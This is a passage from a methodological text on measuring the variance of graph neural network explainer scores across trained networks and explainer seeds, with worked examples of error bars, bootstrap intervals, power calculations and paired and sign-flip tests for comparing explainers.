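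Take invented values of 0.30 for the model seed and 0.02 for the explainer seed, and leave out the instance term for now.

| Design | Networks | Explainer runs per network | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat only the explainer | 1 | 10 | 0.300 |
| Repeat the network and the explainer | 10 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Repeat both, with extra explainer runs | 10 | 10 | 0.095 |

In the first design, the ten scores have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Dividing this by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 0.006, which is almost 50 times too small. The error can't be detected from the data, because runs that share one network don't show the 0.30 variation between networks. The second design captures this variation with the same number of explainer runs. The third needs ten times as many runs and reduces the standard error only in the fourth decimal place.

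With two or more explainer runs per network, the benchmark can estimate both the variance between networks and the variance between explainer runs on the same network. Suppose three networks give AUCs of 0.94 and 0.96, 0.90 and 0.94, and 0.31 and 0.33. The average variance within a network is 0.0004, so the explainer's standard deviation is 0.02. The three network means are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.32, with a variance of 0.1263. The explainer contributes 0.0002 of that, which is its variance divided by the two runs per network. Subtracting this leaves 0.1261, so the standard deviation between networks is 0.36. Three networks are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that differences between networks dominate in this example.

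The formula uses variation in the dataset average rather than in single graphs' scores, so it matters whether an explainer's randomness is separate for each graph or shared across them. GNNExplainer has a separate random start for each graph. If these starts change each graph's AUC by 0.15, the changes partly cancel, and the average over 100 graphs changes by only 0.015. PGExplainer trains one scorer for all graphs, so a poor training run that changes every graph's AUC by 0.15 changes the average by the same amount.

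Whether to include the instance term depends on the claim. If the claim is only about the 100 graphs in the test set, those graphs are fixed and the term is zero. If it is about all graphs that the generator could produce, and the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.20 between graphs, the term is 0.20²/100, or 0.0004, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.02. Using more networks with the same 100 graphs does not reduce this error. In the second design above, including the term would raise the total standard error from 0.095 to 0.097.

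The formula has no term for code and settings. A programming error that lowers every score by 0.1 also lowers the mean by 0.1 but leaves all three variances unchanged.

### What replications found

Replications are the main way to learn about that last source. Holdijk, Boon and colleagues (2021) reimplemented PGExplainer in *[Re] Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*. They found that settings in the paper didn't match those in the published code, and that the code left batch normalisation in training mode. PGExplainer still ranked above GNNExplainer in their results.

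The *Supplementary Material* describes PGExplainer's scorer as a first layer with 64 outputs followed by a second layer with 20 inputs. Two such layers can't be connected, so anyone who builds the method from the text has to guess which number is right or look it up in the code.

It is easy to leave a batch normalisation layer in training mode by mistake. The layer rescales a feature by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch, and afterwards it should use values stored during training. If it stays in training mode, the network's output depends on what else is in the batch. For example, a feature value of 3 becomes 1 in a batch with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, but −1 in a batch with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. Masking edges also shifts the mean and standard deviation, so the explainer optimises against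 a function that differs from the network people would use for predictions. The error affects every seed, so a small standard deviation between seeds does not rule it out.

In a similar test of SubgraphX, Mahlau, Berg and Kayser (2023), in *[Re] On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, reimplemented the method and repeated the original experiments on a smaller scale. On MUTAG they confirmed that SubgraphX had higher fidelity than GNNExplainer. The original paper had called the running time reasonable without defining it, so they set a limit of ten times GNNExplainer's time and measured about seven times. They also had many compatibility problems with the original code, even though it was public.

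The two settings that mattered most for SubgraphX were the number of search iterations and the number of random samples used to estimate each Shapley value. Increasing either improved the explanations but made the method slower. The number of samples also controls part of the explainer variance. The random error of an average over independent samples is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so using four times as many samples halves the error. Two papers can therefore report different means and spreads for SubgraphX because one gave it more computing time.

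Parameter settings can reverse the ranking of two explainers. Tan and colleagues reported that their method CF² beat CF-GNNExplainer when the parameter that balances preserving the prediction against changing it was set to 0.6. Kosan and colleagues set this parameter to 0, so that CF² would only look for edges whose removal changes the prediction, as CF-GNNExplainer does. On BA-Shapes, 91.5% of the edges selected by CF-GNNExplainer then belonged to the motif, compared with 68.9% for CF². On Tree-Grid, the shares were 92.7% and 14.3%.

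Kosan and colleagues had expected the new value to help CF² at this task. They attribute the result to the size penalty, which dominates the rest of CF²'s objective. CF-GNNExplainer also selected fewer edges, averaging 1.4 on both datasets, compared with CF²'s 4.2 on BA-Shapes and 7.0 on Tree-Grid. Keeping one edge inside a motif is easier than keeping seven, so the reversal may be partly due to the number of edges selected as well as the parameter.

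Luo and colleagues tested how much their own settings for PGExplainer matter by trying seven values each for the size penalty and the entropy penalty, from 0 to 5. On BA-Shapes, the AUC stayed between about 0.96 and 0.97. On BA-2motifs, the plotted range runs from 0.7 to 1, far wider than the 0.021 between explainer seeds. If two papers use different penalties on BA-2motifs, that choice alone could explain the difference between their scores.

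### A changed explanation and a changed score

The explanation can vary between runs even when its score stays the same. Suppose an explainer selects six edges in a graph that contains a six-edge house. In the first run, four of the selected edges belong to the house and two do not. In the second run, four again belong to the house, but only two of them were selected before, and both outside edges are new. Precision is 0.67 in both runs, but the two selections share only two of their ten distinct edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.20.

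The AUC can also change even if the top-ranked edges stay the same. In the earlier ten-edge example, moving two motif edges from seventh and eighth place to the last two places lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.67 without changing the top six.

Kosan and colleagues measured how much explanations changed on six real datasets. They ran each explainer with three seeds on the same GCN and compared the top ten edges. They also explained the predictions of three other architectures (GAT, GIN and GraphSAGE) and compared those edges with the ones for GCN. The table gives the average overlap for each comparison for three of their five explainers. One of the explainers, RCExplainer, looks for a set of edges whose removal changes the prediction and which stays the same when the graph changes slightly.

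| Dataset | PGExplainer, new seed | PGExplainer, new architecture | RCExplainer, new seed | RCExplainer, new architecture | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Proteins | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| IMDB-B (film collaborations) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
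| AIDS (molecules) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The overlaps are not comparable between datasets because they depend on graph size. An average AIDS molecule has about 16 edges, so two random lists of ten would overlap by about 0.45. An average IMDB-B graph has about 97 edges, which lowers the random overlap to about 0.05. GNNExplainer's 0.80 on AIDS is therefore less impressive than it looks, and its 0.18 on IMDB-B is low but above chance.

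Kosan and colleagues conclude that agreement across architectures is the hardest kind to achieve. The RCExplainer results support this. Its overlap on IMDB-B falls from 0.73 with a new explainer seed to 0.30 with a new architecture, so the network clearly makes a difference. For GNNExplainer the two overlaps are almost equal. Its edge lists differ nearly as much when only the explainer seed changes, so an overlap of 0.17 on IMDB-B is no evidence that GCN and GIN rely on different edges. Any comparison between networks needs the overlap between explainer seeds as a baseline.

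Symmetric edges may cause some of the differences between explainer seeds, and redundant evidence probably causes others. When Kosan and colleagues removed the explanations and retrained the network on what was left, it often predicted the labels about as well as before.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the model seed, because a new architecture changes much more than the initial weights. Sahoo and Mishra come closer with GRAFT, which ranks the node features that matter most for each class, such as the words that mark a paper as belonging to one research field. GRAFT averages Integrated Gradients over ten nodes per class, which it selects by a fixed rule. Nothing in the procedure is random once the network is trained, so any difference between runs must come from the network or the data split.

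Across five seeds, the overlap between the top 20 features ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. On Cora, a citation network, it was 0.90 for GCN but 0.21 for GIN. These values compare feature lists rather than edge masks, so they can't be applied to motif benchmarks. But they show that retraining can change most of an explanation even when the explainer is deterministic.

If a network is retrained and its explanation changes, both explanations may be correct, because the second network may have learned a different rule. If only the explainer seed changes, the network is the same, so a different rule can't account for the new explanation. Both explanations may still be sufficient, but the choice between them was arbitrary.

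The choice of instances can have the same effect on a fixed network. Sahoo and Mishra chose the ten nodes at random instead of by their fixed rule, and repeated this five times. The feature lists from different draws overlapped by only 0.19 on Cora and 0.12 on CiteSeer, another citation network. Keeping only the selected features nevertheless gave a fidelity score of 0.78 on Cora, slightly above the 0.76 with the fixed rule.

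High overlap between seeds may not mean that the selected features are useful. Their highest overlap, 1.00, came from GIN on Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages with five classes. With only the selected features, the score was 0.200 with a standard deviation of 0.000, which matches a network that always predicts the same class, if the score is averaged over the classes. GIN on Photo, a graph of Amazon products with eight classes, had an overlap of 0.95 and a score of 0.134, again close to what a constant prediction would get. If nearly all the features had importance scores of zero, the software might return the same 20 for every seed just because they come first in the array.

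## Planning the runs and computing the error bar

Retraining the target network can change an explainer's score substantially, so a benchmark needs several trained networks, and its error bar should measure how much the score varies across them.

### What the claim covers

The right error bar depends on the claim. If a company wants to know how well an explainer works on the one network it uses, every repetition keeps that network and changes only the explainer seed and perhaps the graphs. A paper about a new explainer usually makes a broader claim, such as that the method works on GCNs trained on BA-2motifs. The networks in the experiment are then a sample of all the networks that the same training procedure could produce. A seed-level error bar is an interval that includes the variation between these networks.

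Researchers should write down their claim before they train anything. It should name the architecture, the training procedure and the minimum accuracy, and state whether the dataset is one fixed copy or any dataset the generator could produce. Published protocols can omit some of these details. In *GraphFramEx*, Amara and colleagues trained a network for each dataset, explained 100 test nodes and ran every experiment with five seeds. The description doesn't make clear whether the network also varied with the seed, so readers can't tell whether the error bars apply to one network or to many.

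### One number per network

For the broader claim, the benchmark proceeds as follows.

1. Fix the architecture, the accuracy floor and the number of networks, $G$.
2. Tune the explainers on networks that will not appear in the results.
3. Train new networks, each with its own model seed, until $G$ of them pass the floor. Count the ones that fail.
4. Run every explainer on all $G$ networks, using the same graphs for every explainer. Repeat each run $E$ times if the explainer is random.
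5. For each explainer and network, average the scores over the graphs and the explainer runs.
6. Compute the mean and the error bar from these $G$ averages.

If $a_{g,e,i}$ is the AUC for graph $i$ in explainer run $e$ on network $g$, and there are $N$ graphs, the score for network $g$ is

$$x_g=\frac{1}{E\,N}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_{g,e,i}$$

Suppose an invented explainer A runs twice on the first network, and its AUC over 100 graphs averages 0.93 in one run and 0.95 in the other. The score for that network is 0.94. With the nine other networks, the full set is

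0.94, 0.91, 0.96, 0.55, 0.93, 0.95, 0.90, 0.62, 0.94, 0.92.

These ten numbers are the data for the error bar, although they summarise 2,000 explanations.

The best number of explainer runs per network depends on what they cost. Let $c_{\text{net}}$ be the time it takes to train a network and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the time for one explainer run over all the graphs. For a fixed total time, the variance formula for nested runs gives the smallest standard error at

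$$E=\frac{\sigma_{\text{explainer}}}{\sigma_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{net}}}{c_{\text{exp}}}}$$

If training takes ten times as long as explaining, and the standard deviations are 0.02 for the explainer seed and 0.15 for the model seed, the formula gives 0.42 runs per network, so one is enough and any spare time should go into training more networks. If both standard deviations are 0.15, about three runs per network are best. A gradient method never needs more than one run per network.

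### An accuracy floor

The accuracy floor excludes networks that have not learned the task. Amara and colleagues found that explainers score lower on predictions the network gets wrong. Of the 15 papers on node classification in their survey, only eight report the network's accuracy, and it is above 0.80 in seven of them.

Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) compared ten explainers on eight architectures in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*. For each architecture and dataset, they looked for the simplest configuration that reached 95% training accuracy. They dropped the combination if they found none, which removed seven of 42. They don't seem to have applied this rule consistently, since their table lists one network with 92% training accuracy and doesn't mark it as excluded.

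It is better to set the accuracy floor on graphs the network has not seen, because a network can memorise its training data. The floor should also be reachable. In *GraphFramEx*, the network for Tree-Grid had a test accuracy of 0.895, so it would have failed a floor of 0.95 on test data, while the networks for the other four synthetic datasets would have passed.

Any floor on test accuracy limits the claim to networks that pass it. If a group has to train 16 networks to get ten that pass, its results describe the better-trained 10 in 16, and the paper should give both numbers. Chen and colleagues' ten networks on BA-2motifs had a mean test accuracy of 0.934, so a floor of 0.95 would have removed at least one of them, and probably several.

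The accuracy floor must not depend on the explanation scores. Two of explainer A's runs are much worse than the rest, and a researcher who saw those scores before setting the floor could probably find one that excludes both networks.

### Which instances to average

Longa and colleagues explained only the graphs or nodes that the network classified correctly. This is reasonable, but every network makes different mistakes, so the list of instances differs between networks. The list only needs to be the same for every explainer on a given network. Keeping only the graphs that every network classifies correctly would discard about 40% of them, assuming ten networks with 95% accuracy and independent errors.

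Dropping instances because of the explainer's output is a more serious problem. Longa and colleagues discarded explanations whose largest and smallest scores differed by less than 0.001, because such flat masks carry almost no information. A flat mask is a failure of the explainer, however, so discarding it can inflate the score. If an explainer gives flat masks for 40 of 100 graphs and averages an AUC of 0.95 on the other 60, dropping the 40 leaves a score of 0.95. Counting each of them as 0.5, the AUC when all edges tie, gives 0.77.

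They also kept only the best-explained class for each combination of dataset, network and explainer before ranking. This rule ranks an explainer with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.60 on the two classes above one with 0.85 on both, even though the first has a lower average (0.78 against 0.85). Researchers making a claim about only one class should choose that class before they see the scores.

### Tuning

Every explainer in the comparison, including the older methods, should get the same tuning effort. Trying many settings and keeping the best one raises the measured score even when the settings are equally good. Suppose 49 settings of an explainer have the same true mean AUC, and each measured mean has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best measured mean will be about 0.045 too high. If the new method gets this search and the baseline runs with its default settings,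 two equally good explainers can appear to differ by about that much. In practice, the inflation is smaller because all the settings run on the same networks and so partly share their errors.

Training new networks for the final results removes the bias from tuning. If model seeds 1 to 5 are used for tuning and seeds 101 to 110 for the final results, chance errors that favored a setting on the first five networks don't carry over to the other ten. Seeds that the researchers used while developing the method count as tuning seeds, since they influenced its design.

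Even a careful search for settings adds variation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* for ordinary prediction tasks, such as classifying images. They ran 20 independent searches for each of three tuning methods, with up to 200 trials per search, and kept the other random choices fixed. On average, the choice of settings caused about as much variance as the initial weights did.

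The ideal experiment would repeat the tuning for every run, but few groups have enough computing power for that. Bouthillier and colleagues also studied a plan that tunes once and repeats only the training. All its runs use the settings found by one search, which can bias their average. They found that varying more of the other sources of randomness, such as the data split, the order of the training data and the initial weights, brought this plan closer to the ideal one while using 51 times less computing. This helps because the errors of runs with less in common cancel better in the average.

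For an explainer benchmark, this suggests giving each network a new data split, and also a newly generated dataset if the claim covers the generator. The standard deviation between runs may rise, but it then includes more of the variation that the claim covers. Measuring the effect of the model seed alone requires a separate experiment with a fixed split.

### Architecture

Results on ten GCNs don't show how well an explainer works on other architectures. Longa and colleagues found that in graph classification, GCN was on average the easiest architecture to explain and GIN the hardest, by both AUC and fidelity. They couldn't say why, since their GIN used only a single-layer network in each message-passing step and was no more complex than GCN in that respect. Amara and colleagues also found that results differed among GCN, GIN and GAT.

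Longa and colleagues' overall ranking is harder to interpret because they excluded models that fell below an accuracy floor. GAT and GraphSAGE passed the floor on only one of the four graph-classification datasets, so their averages cover different tasks from GCN's. The tables also give one accuracy per combination and no spread between seeds. A single GIN that happened to be hard to explain could have influenced the result on a dataset, but GIN came last on three of the four, so bad luck is a less likely explanation.

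The benchmark should train $G$ networks of each architecture and report each architecture separately, because architectures are chosen deliberately rather than drawn at random like seeds. Five GCNs and five GINs should not be pooled as ten repetitions of the same experiment. If an explainer scores about 0.95 on every GCN and 0.65 on every GIN, the pooled mean of 0.80 doesn't reflect its accuracy on either architecture. Three architectures with ten seeds each require 30 networks, and testing five explainers on each network requires 150 runs.

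Differences between architectures need error bars too. Chen and colleagues found that PGExplainer's mean AUC on BA-2motifs was 0.084 higher with GIN than with GCN. With ten networks of each kind and standard deviations above 0.3, the standard error of that difference is about 0.14, so the data don't show which architecture suits PGExplainer better.

### Standard deviation, standard error and the t-interval

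With $\bar x$ for the mean of the $G$ network scores, the standard deviation and the standard error are

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{g=1}^{G}(x_g-\bar x)^2},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt{G}}$$

Explainer A has a mean of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.148, so its standard error is 0.148/√10, or 0.047.

The standard deviation measures how much the score varies between networks. Training more networks gives a better estimate of it but doesn't make it smaller. The standard error measures how far the mean of these ten scores is likely to be from the mean over all networks trained this way. With 40 networks and the same standard deviation, the standard error would fall to 0.023.

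The usual 95% interval is

$$\bar x\pm t_{G-1}\,\mathrm{SE}$$

The multiplier $t_{G-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution. It is larger than the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is estimated from only a few runs. For ten networks it is 2.262, and explainer A's interval runs from 0.756 to 0.968. If somebody repeated the entire experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true mean, provided the networks are independent and the mean of ten scores is roughly normally distributed.

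The table shows how the interval shrinks as the number of networks grows, if the standard deviation stays at 0.148. The last column is the chance that an experiment contains no failed runs, if one network in five fails by scoring very low.

| Networks | Multiplier | Half-width of the interval | Chance of no failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 0.368 | 51% |
| 5 | 2.776 | 0.184 | 33% |
| 10 | 2.262 | 0.106 | 11% |
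| 20 | 2.093 | 0.069 | 1% |
| 40 | 2.023 | 0.047 | 0.01% |

### The two failed runs

Eight of explainer A's scores lie between 0.90 and 0.96, and the other two are 0.55 and 0.62. The mean, 0.862, falls in the gap between these two groups. The median, 0.925, better reflects what a user would see on a typical network, but it doesn't show the two failures. Those failures lower the mean, so both the mean and the median are worth reporting here.

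Without the two low scores, the mean would be 0.931 and the interval 0.914 to 0.948, about a sixth as wide. That interval would be wrong for the original claim, because anyone who trains a new network may also get a failure. The low scores should stay in unless those networks fail a criterion that the researchers set in advance.

Two failures in ten also leave the failure rate very uncertain. The Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, runs from 6% to 51%.

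Comparing the explainers can help show why the runs failed. If every explainer does badly on the fourth network, that network may use a different rule from the planted one, which interventions on the motif can test. If only explainer A does badly, it can be rerun on the same network with a new explainer seed. A new score of 0.93 would suggest that the first optimisation run was poor, while another score near 0.55 would suggest that the method doesn't work well on this network.

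Skewed scores like these make the t-interval less reliable, especially in small experiments. If the researchers had stopped after the first three networks, with scores of 0.94, 0.91 and 0.96, the interval would have been 0.874 to 0.999, which doesn't contain the mean of all ten. The large multiplier doesn't make up for the standard deviation, which is only 0.025 because the three scores include no failure.

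After five networks, including one failure, the interval would have been 0.643 to 1.073. It goes above 1, the highest possible AUC, because the formula extends it equally far on both sides of the mean. Cutting the interval off at 1 removes the impossible values but doesn't correct the lower end. A table that gives the mean and standard deviation as 0.862 ± 0.148 has the same problem, since the upper end would be 1.01.

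You can compute a confidence interval for the median without assuming a shape for the score distribution. With ten independent scores, the true median lies between the second lowest and the second highest in about 98% of experiments. For explainer A, that interval is 0.62 to 0.95. It is wide, but it stays within the range of possible scores and shows that the uncertainty is mostly on the low side.

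A plot with one dot for each of the ten networks avoids most of these difficulties and takes hardly more space than an error bar. An explainer that scored 0.72 on five networks and 1.00 on the other five would have a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.148, nearly the same as explainer A's. A table with only the mean and standard deviation would make the two look alike, but the dots would show that explainer A works well on most networks and fails on a few, while the other is perfect on half of them and mediocre on the rest.

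### A bootstrap over networks

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. Here, a program draws ten networks at random, with replacement, from the ten in the experiment, so some networks appear several times and others not at all. It averages their scores, repeats both steps perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

The program has to resample whole networks, including all of each network's graphs and explainer runs. If it drew individual graphs from the pooled list, nearly every resample would contain about the same share of graphs from the two bad networks, and the result would not reflect the variation between networks.

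For explainer A, this gives an interval of about 0.76 to 0.94. It extends further below the mean than above it, as it should with these data, and it can't go beyond 1 because every resampled mean is an average of observed scores. About 11% of the resamples contain neither of the failed runs.

The bootstrap also has weaknesses when there are few networks. In this example, its interval is about 18% narrower than the t-interval, mainly because it doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from only ten scores. It also can't include outcomes that are absent from the data, so with only the first three networks, no resampled average could fall below 0.91. For ten networks, the t-interval is the more cautious default, and the bootstrap is a useful check on skew. If the two differ greatly, the dots will usually show why.

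### Why more graphs don't replace more networks

A benchmark can explain thousands of graphs with little compute, but using individual graphs as the sample makes the error bar too small. Suppose explainer A runs on 100 graphs for each of the ten networks, and the AUCs of single graphs have a standard deviation of 0.20 within each network. Differences between networks raise the standard deviation of all 1,000 AUCs to about 0.25. Treating these AUCs as independent gives a standard error of 0.25/√1,000, or 0.008, and a 95% half-width of 0.016. The half-width from the ten network scores is 0.106, almost seven times as large.

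The 1,000 scores aren't independent, because the 100 AUCs from the fourth network are all low for the same reason. Explaining 10,000 graphs per network would give ten very precise averages, but the fourth would still be about 0.55, and the mean of the ten would be almost as uncertain as before.

In *Attribution Through the Decoder*, Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026) found a gap of similar size outside graph learning. Their networks estimate where a person in a photograph is looking, and the explanations are heatmaps of the important pixels. They compared two versions of one heatmap method by deleting the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the predicted direction moved. They trained five networks from different initial weights and tested each on the same 2,996 images.

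With 10% of the pixels deleted, the new version moved the prediction 1.97 degrees further than the old one. Resampling the images gave a 95% interval with a half-width of about 0.10 degrees. The differences for the five networks had a standard deviation of 0.47 degrees, so the t-interval across networks had a half-width of 2.776 × 0.47/√5, or 0.58 degrees, about six times the half-width from resampling images. Both intervals exclude zero.

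The choice matters when differences are smaller. In an earlier analysis with three networks and 70% of the pixels deleted, the image-based interval excluded zero, but the test over networks was far from significant. With five networks, the image-based interval also included zero. Bin Zaqy and Bent note that adding training runs, not images, resolved the conflict.

Their table shows that it persists at other deletion levels. With 80% of the pixels deleted, the difference was −0.48 degrees. The difference had a standard deviation of 0.94 degrees across the five networks, which gives an interval from about −1.65 to 0.69, so a new set of networks could easily favour either version. The interval from images was −0.53 to −0.42, which would lead a reader to conclude that the old version is better.

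They also report that the new version appeared to have a 23% advantage on their first network, averaged over all deletion levels. On the five networks they trained later, the advantages were all smaller, between 5.2% and 22.5%.

Even the wider interval doesn't cover how the result would change with other people in the training or test data, because the five networks shared one data split and all 2,996 images show the same person.

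Explaining more graphs helps when the networks hardly differ. GNNExplainer's AUC on Fluoride-Carbonyl had a standard deviation of 0.018 between Chen and colleagues' networks, which gives a standard error of 0.006 for ten networks. If the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.20 between graphs and the benchmark explains 100 of them, the variation between graphs contributes a standard error of 0.02 to any claim about new molecules. In that case, extra computing time should go into explaining more graphs.

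Bouthillier and colleagues found something similar for prediction accuracy. In their experiments, the choice of data caused the most variance, and the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. The same may not hold for explanations, because networks with similar accuracy can respond differently to masked graphs. A pilot with a few networks shows which source of variance is largest.

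### How many networks are enough

The number depends on the smallest gap between explainers that the researchers want to detect. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the true gap has that size, 80% of such experiments will find a significant difference at the 5% level. If each explainer runs on its own separate set of networks, the number needed per explainer is approximately

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

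where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between networks and $\delta$ is the gap. For a gap of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.30, this gives about 565 networks per explainer, or 1,130 in total.

A standard deviation of 0.30 is realistic for PGExplainer on BA-2motifs, where Chen and colleagues measured 0.326. Their method, STORE, trains a copy of the network on graphs with fractional edge weights and then explains the copy. STORE reduced the standard deviation to 0.232, but the formula still gives about 340 networks per explainer at that value.

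Running both explainers on the same networks can save most of this work. The experiment then needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_d^2}{\delta^2},\qquad \sigma_d^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Here $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are those of the two explainers, and $r$ is the correlation between their scores across networks. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10, about 32 networks are enough to detect a gap of 0.05. (For samples this small, the t distribution adds about two more.)

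How much pairing saves depends on the correlation. The table assumes that each explainer has a standard deviation of 0.30.

| Correlation between explainers | Standard deviation of the differences | Networks needed for a gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 565 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 283 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 113 |
| 0.944 | 0.10 | 32 |

The figure of 32 therefore holds only if the two explainers succeed and fail on almost exactly the same networks. This is plausible for two variants of one method but not for very different methods. On BA-2motifs, the standard deviations were 0.326 for PGExplainer and 0.107 for GNNExplainer. Even if their scores were perfectly correlated, the differences between them would have a standard deviation of 0.219, and detecting a gap of 0.05 would take about 150 networks.

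Other datasets need far fewer networks. On Fluoride-Carbonyl, the same two explainers had standard deviations of 0.031 and 0.018, so five or six networks per explainer would be enough even without pairing. A fixed number of seeds, such as ten, is therefore more than enough for some datasets and far too few for others. With ten networks per explainer, an experiment has 80% power to detect gaps of about 0.40 or more if the explainers run on separate networks and each has a standard deviation of 0.30. If the explainers share the networks and the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, it can detect gaps of about 0.10 or more with the same power.

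A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. For ten networks with a standard deviation of 0.148, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.10 to 0.27 if the scores are normally distributed, and skew makes the estimate less certain. The required number of networks grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the upper end of that range requires seven times as many networks as the lower end. Planning with a value from the upper part of the range is safer, as is fixing the final number of networks before looking at which explainer is ahead.

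## Deciding whether one explainer beats another

Suppose the researchers who tested explainer A also run explainer B on the same ten networks and graphs. The last row of the table gives the paired difference, which is A's AUC minus B's on the same network.

| Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer A | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
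| Explainer B | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| A minus B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A's mean is 0.862 and B's is 0.838, a gap of 0.024. Their 95% intervals, 0.756 to 0.968 for A and 0.725 to 0.951 for B, overlap almost entirely. But A scored higher on all ten networks, which would be unlikely if the two explainers were equally good.

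### Paired and unpaired tests

An unpaired test treats the scores as if each explainer had run on ten networks of its own. The uncertainty of the gap then includes the full spread of both sets of scores:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{G}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.148^2+0.158^2}{10}}=0.068$$

The 95% interval for the gap is −0.12 to 0.17, using a t multiplier of 2.101 for 20 scores in two groups. If the explainers were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur with probability 0.73 (the p-value).

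A paired test subtracts one explainer's score from the other's on each network and analyzes the ten differences. Their standard deviation is only 0.0143, so the standard error is 0.0045, the confidence interval is 0.014 to 0.034 and the p-value is about 0.0005. The gap is 0.024 in both the paired and unpaired tests, but the researchers would need about 640 networks per explainer to detect it reliably without pairing.

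Pairing helps here because both explainers fail on networks 4 and 8. Those failures account for most of the spread in each row, and they nearly cancel when one row is subtracted from the other. The correlation between the two rows is 0.998.

The unpaired test also wrongly assumes that scores from the same network are independent. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) gives the same reason for using a paired t-test over 50 seeds to compare learning algorithms that share data splits. Two explainers can also share the trained network itself.

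The benefit of pairing depends on both explainers scoring badly on the same networks. Suppose B's two bad scores had been on networks 1 and 2 instead, with the 0.92 and 0.90 moved to networks 4 and 8. B's mean, its standard deviation and the gap between A and B would be unchanged. But the differences would now include 0.43, 0.34, −0.37 and −0.28, and the paired interval would run from −0.15 to 0.19. A table of means and standard deviations would be identical in both cases, even though A is reliably better only in the original one.

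*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for computer simulations. Pairing loses little precision when the scores are uncorrelated, since with ten pairs the t multiplier rises only from 2.101 to 2.262. Researchers should choose the paired test before they see the scores, not switch to whichever test favours their method.

Two explainers can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap and their runs aren't paired. If each explainer runs on its own set of ten networks and their 95% intervals are equally wide, those intervals can overlap by about a third of their width while the difference is still significant at the 5% level.

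### The exact sign-flip test

The paired t-test assumes that the mean difference is roughly normally distributed, which is hard to check with ten values. The sign-flip test avoids this assumption. Swapping the names of A and B on one network only changes the sign of that network's difference, so if A and B were interchangeable, each difference would have been just as likely to occur with the opposite sign.

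The test therefore goes through every possible combination of signs, which for ten networks is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. For each combination, it adds up the ten differences with those signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total.

A's total advantage is 0.24. Only two of the 1,024 sign combinations reach that size, all plus and all minus, so the p-value is 2/1,024, or 0.002, which is the smallest that ten differences can give.

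The sizes of the differences matter as well as their signs. If A had lost by 0.01 on network 2 instead of winning by 0.01, the total would be 0.22. Ten combinations reach that total, so the p-value would be 0.01. If A had instead lost by 0.05 on network 8, the total would be 0.14, which 146 combinations reach, so the p-value would also be 0.14. A sign test, which only counts wins and losses, gives 0.02 in both cases.

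With few networks the test can't reach the 5% level at all:

| Networks | Sign combinations | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.002 |

A wins on each of the first five networks. The paired t-test gives p = 0.02, but the sign-flip test gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value it can reach with five differences. The t-test can go lower because it assumes the differences are normally distributed, and with only five values the significant result depends heavily on that assumption.

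Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, applied a sign-flip test to small improvements in image and text classifiers, using three paired seeds. One change to a text classifier raised its accuracy by 1.03 percentage points on average. An unpaired t-test gave a p-value of 0.003, and the sign-flip test gave 0.24. The smallest exact p-value possible with three pairs is 0.25, but Du estimated the value from randomly drawn signs. Du sees the lack of significant results as a useful safeguard against exaggerated claims.

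However, a test with three seeds would have given the same result for a 50-point improvement, so it provides no information about these changes. Du also expects the method to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, but under Du's own 5% rule it needs at least six.

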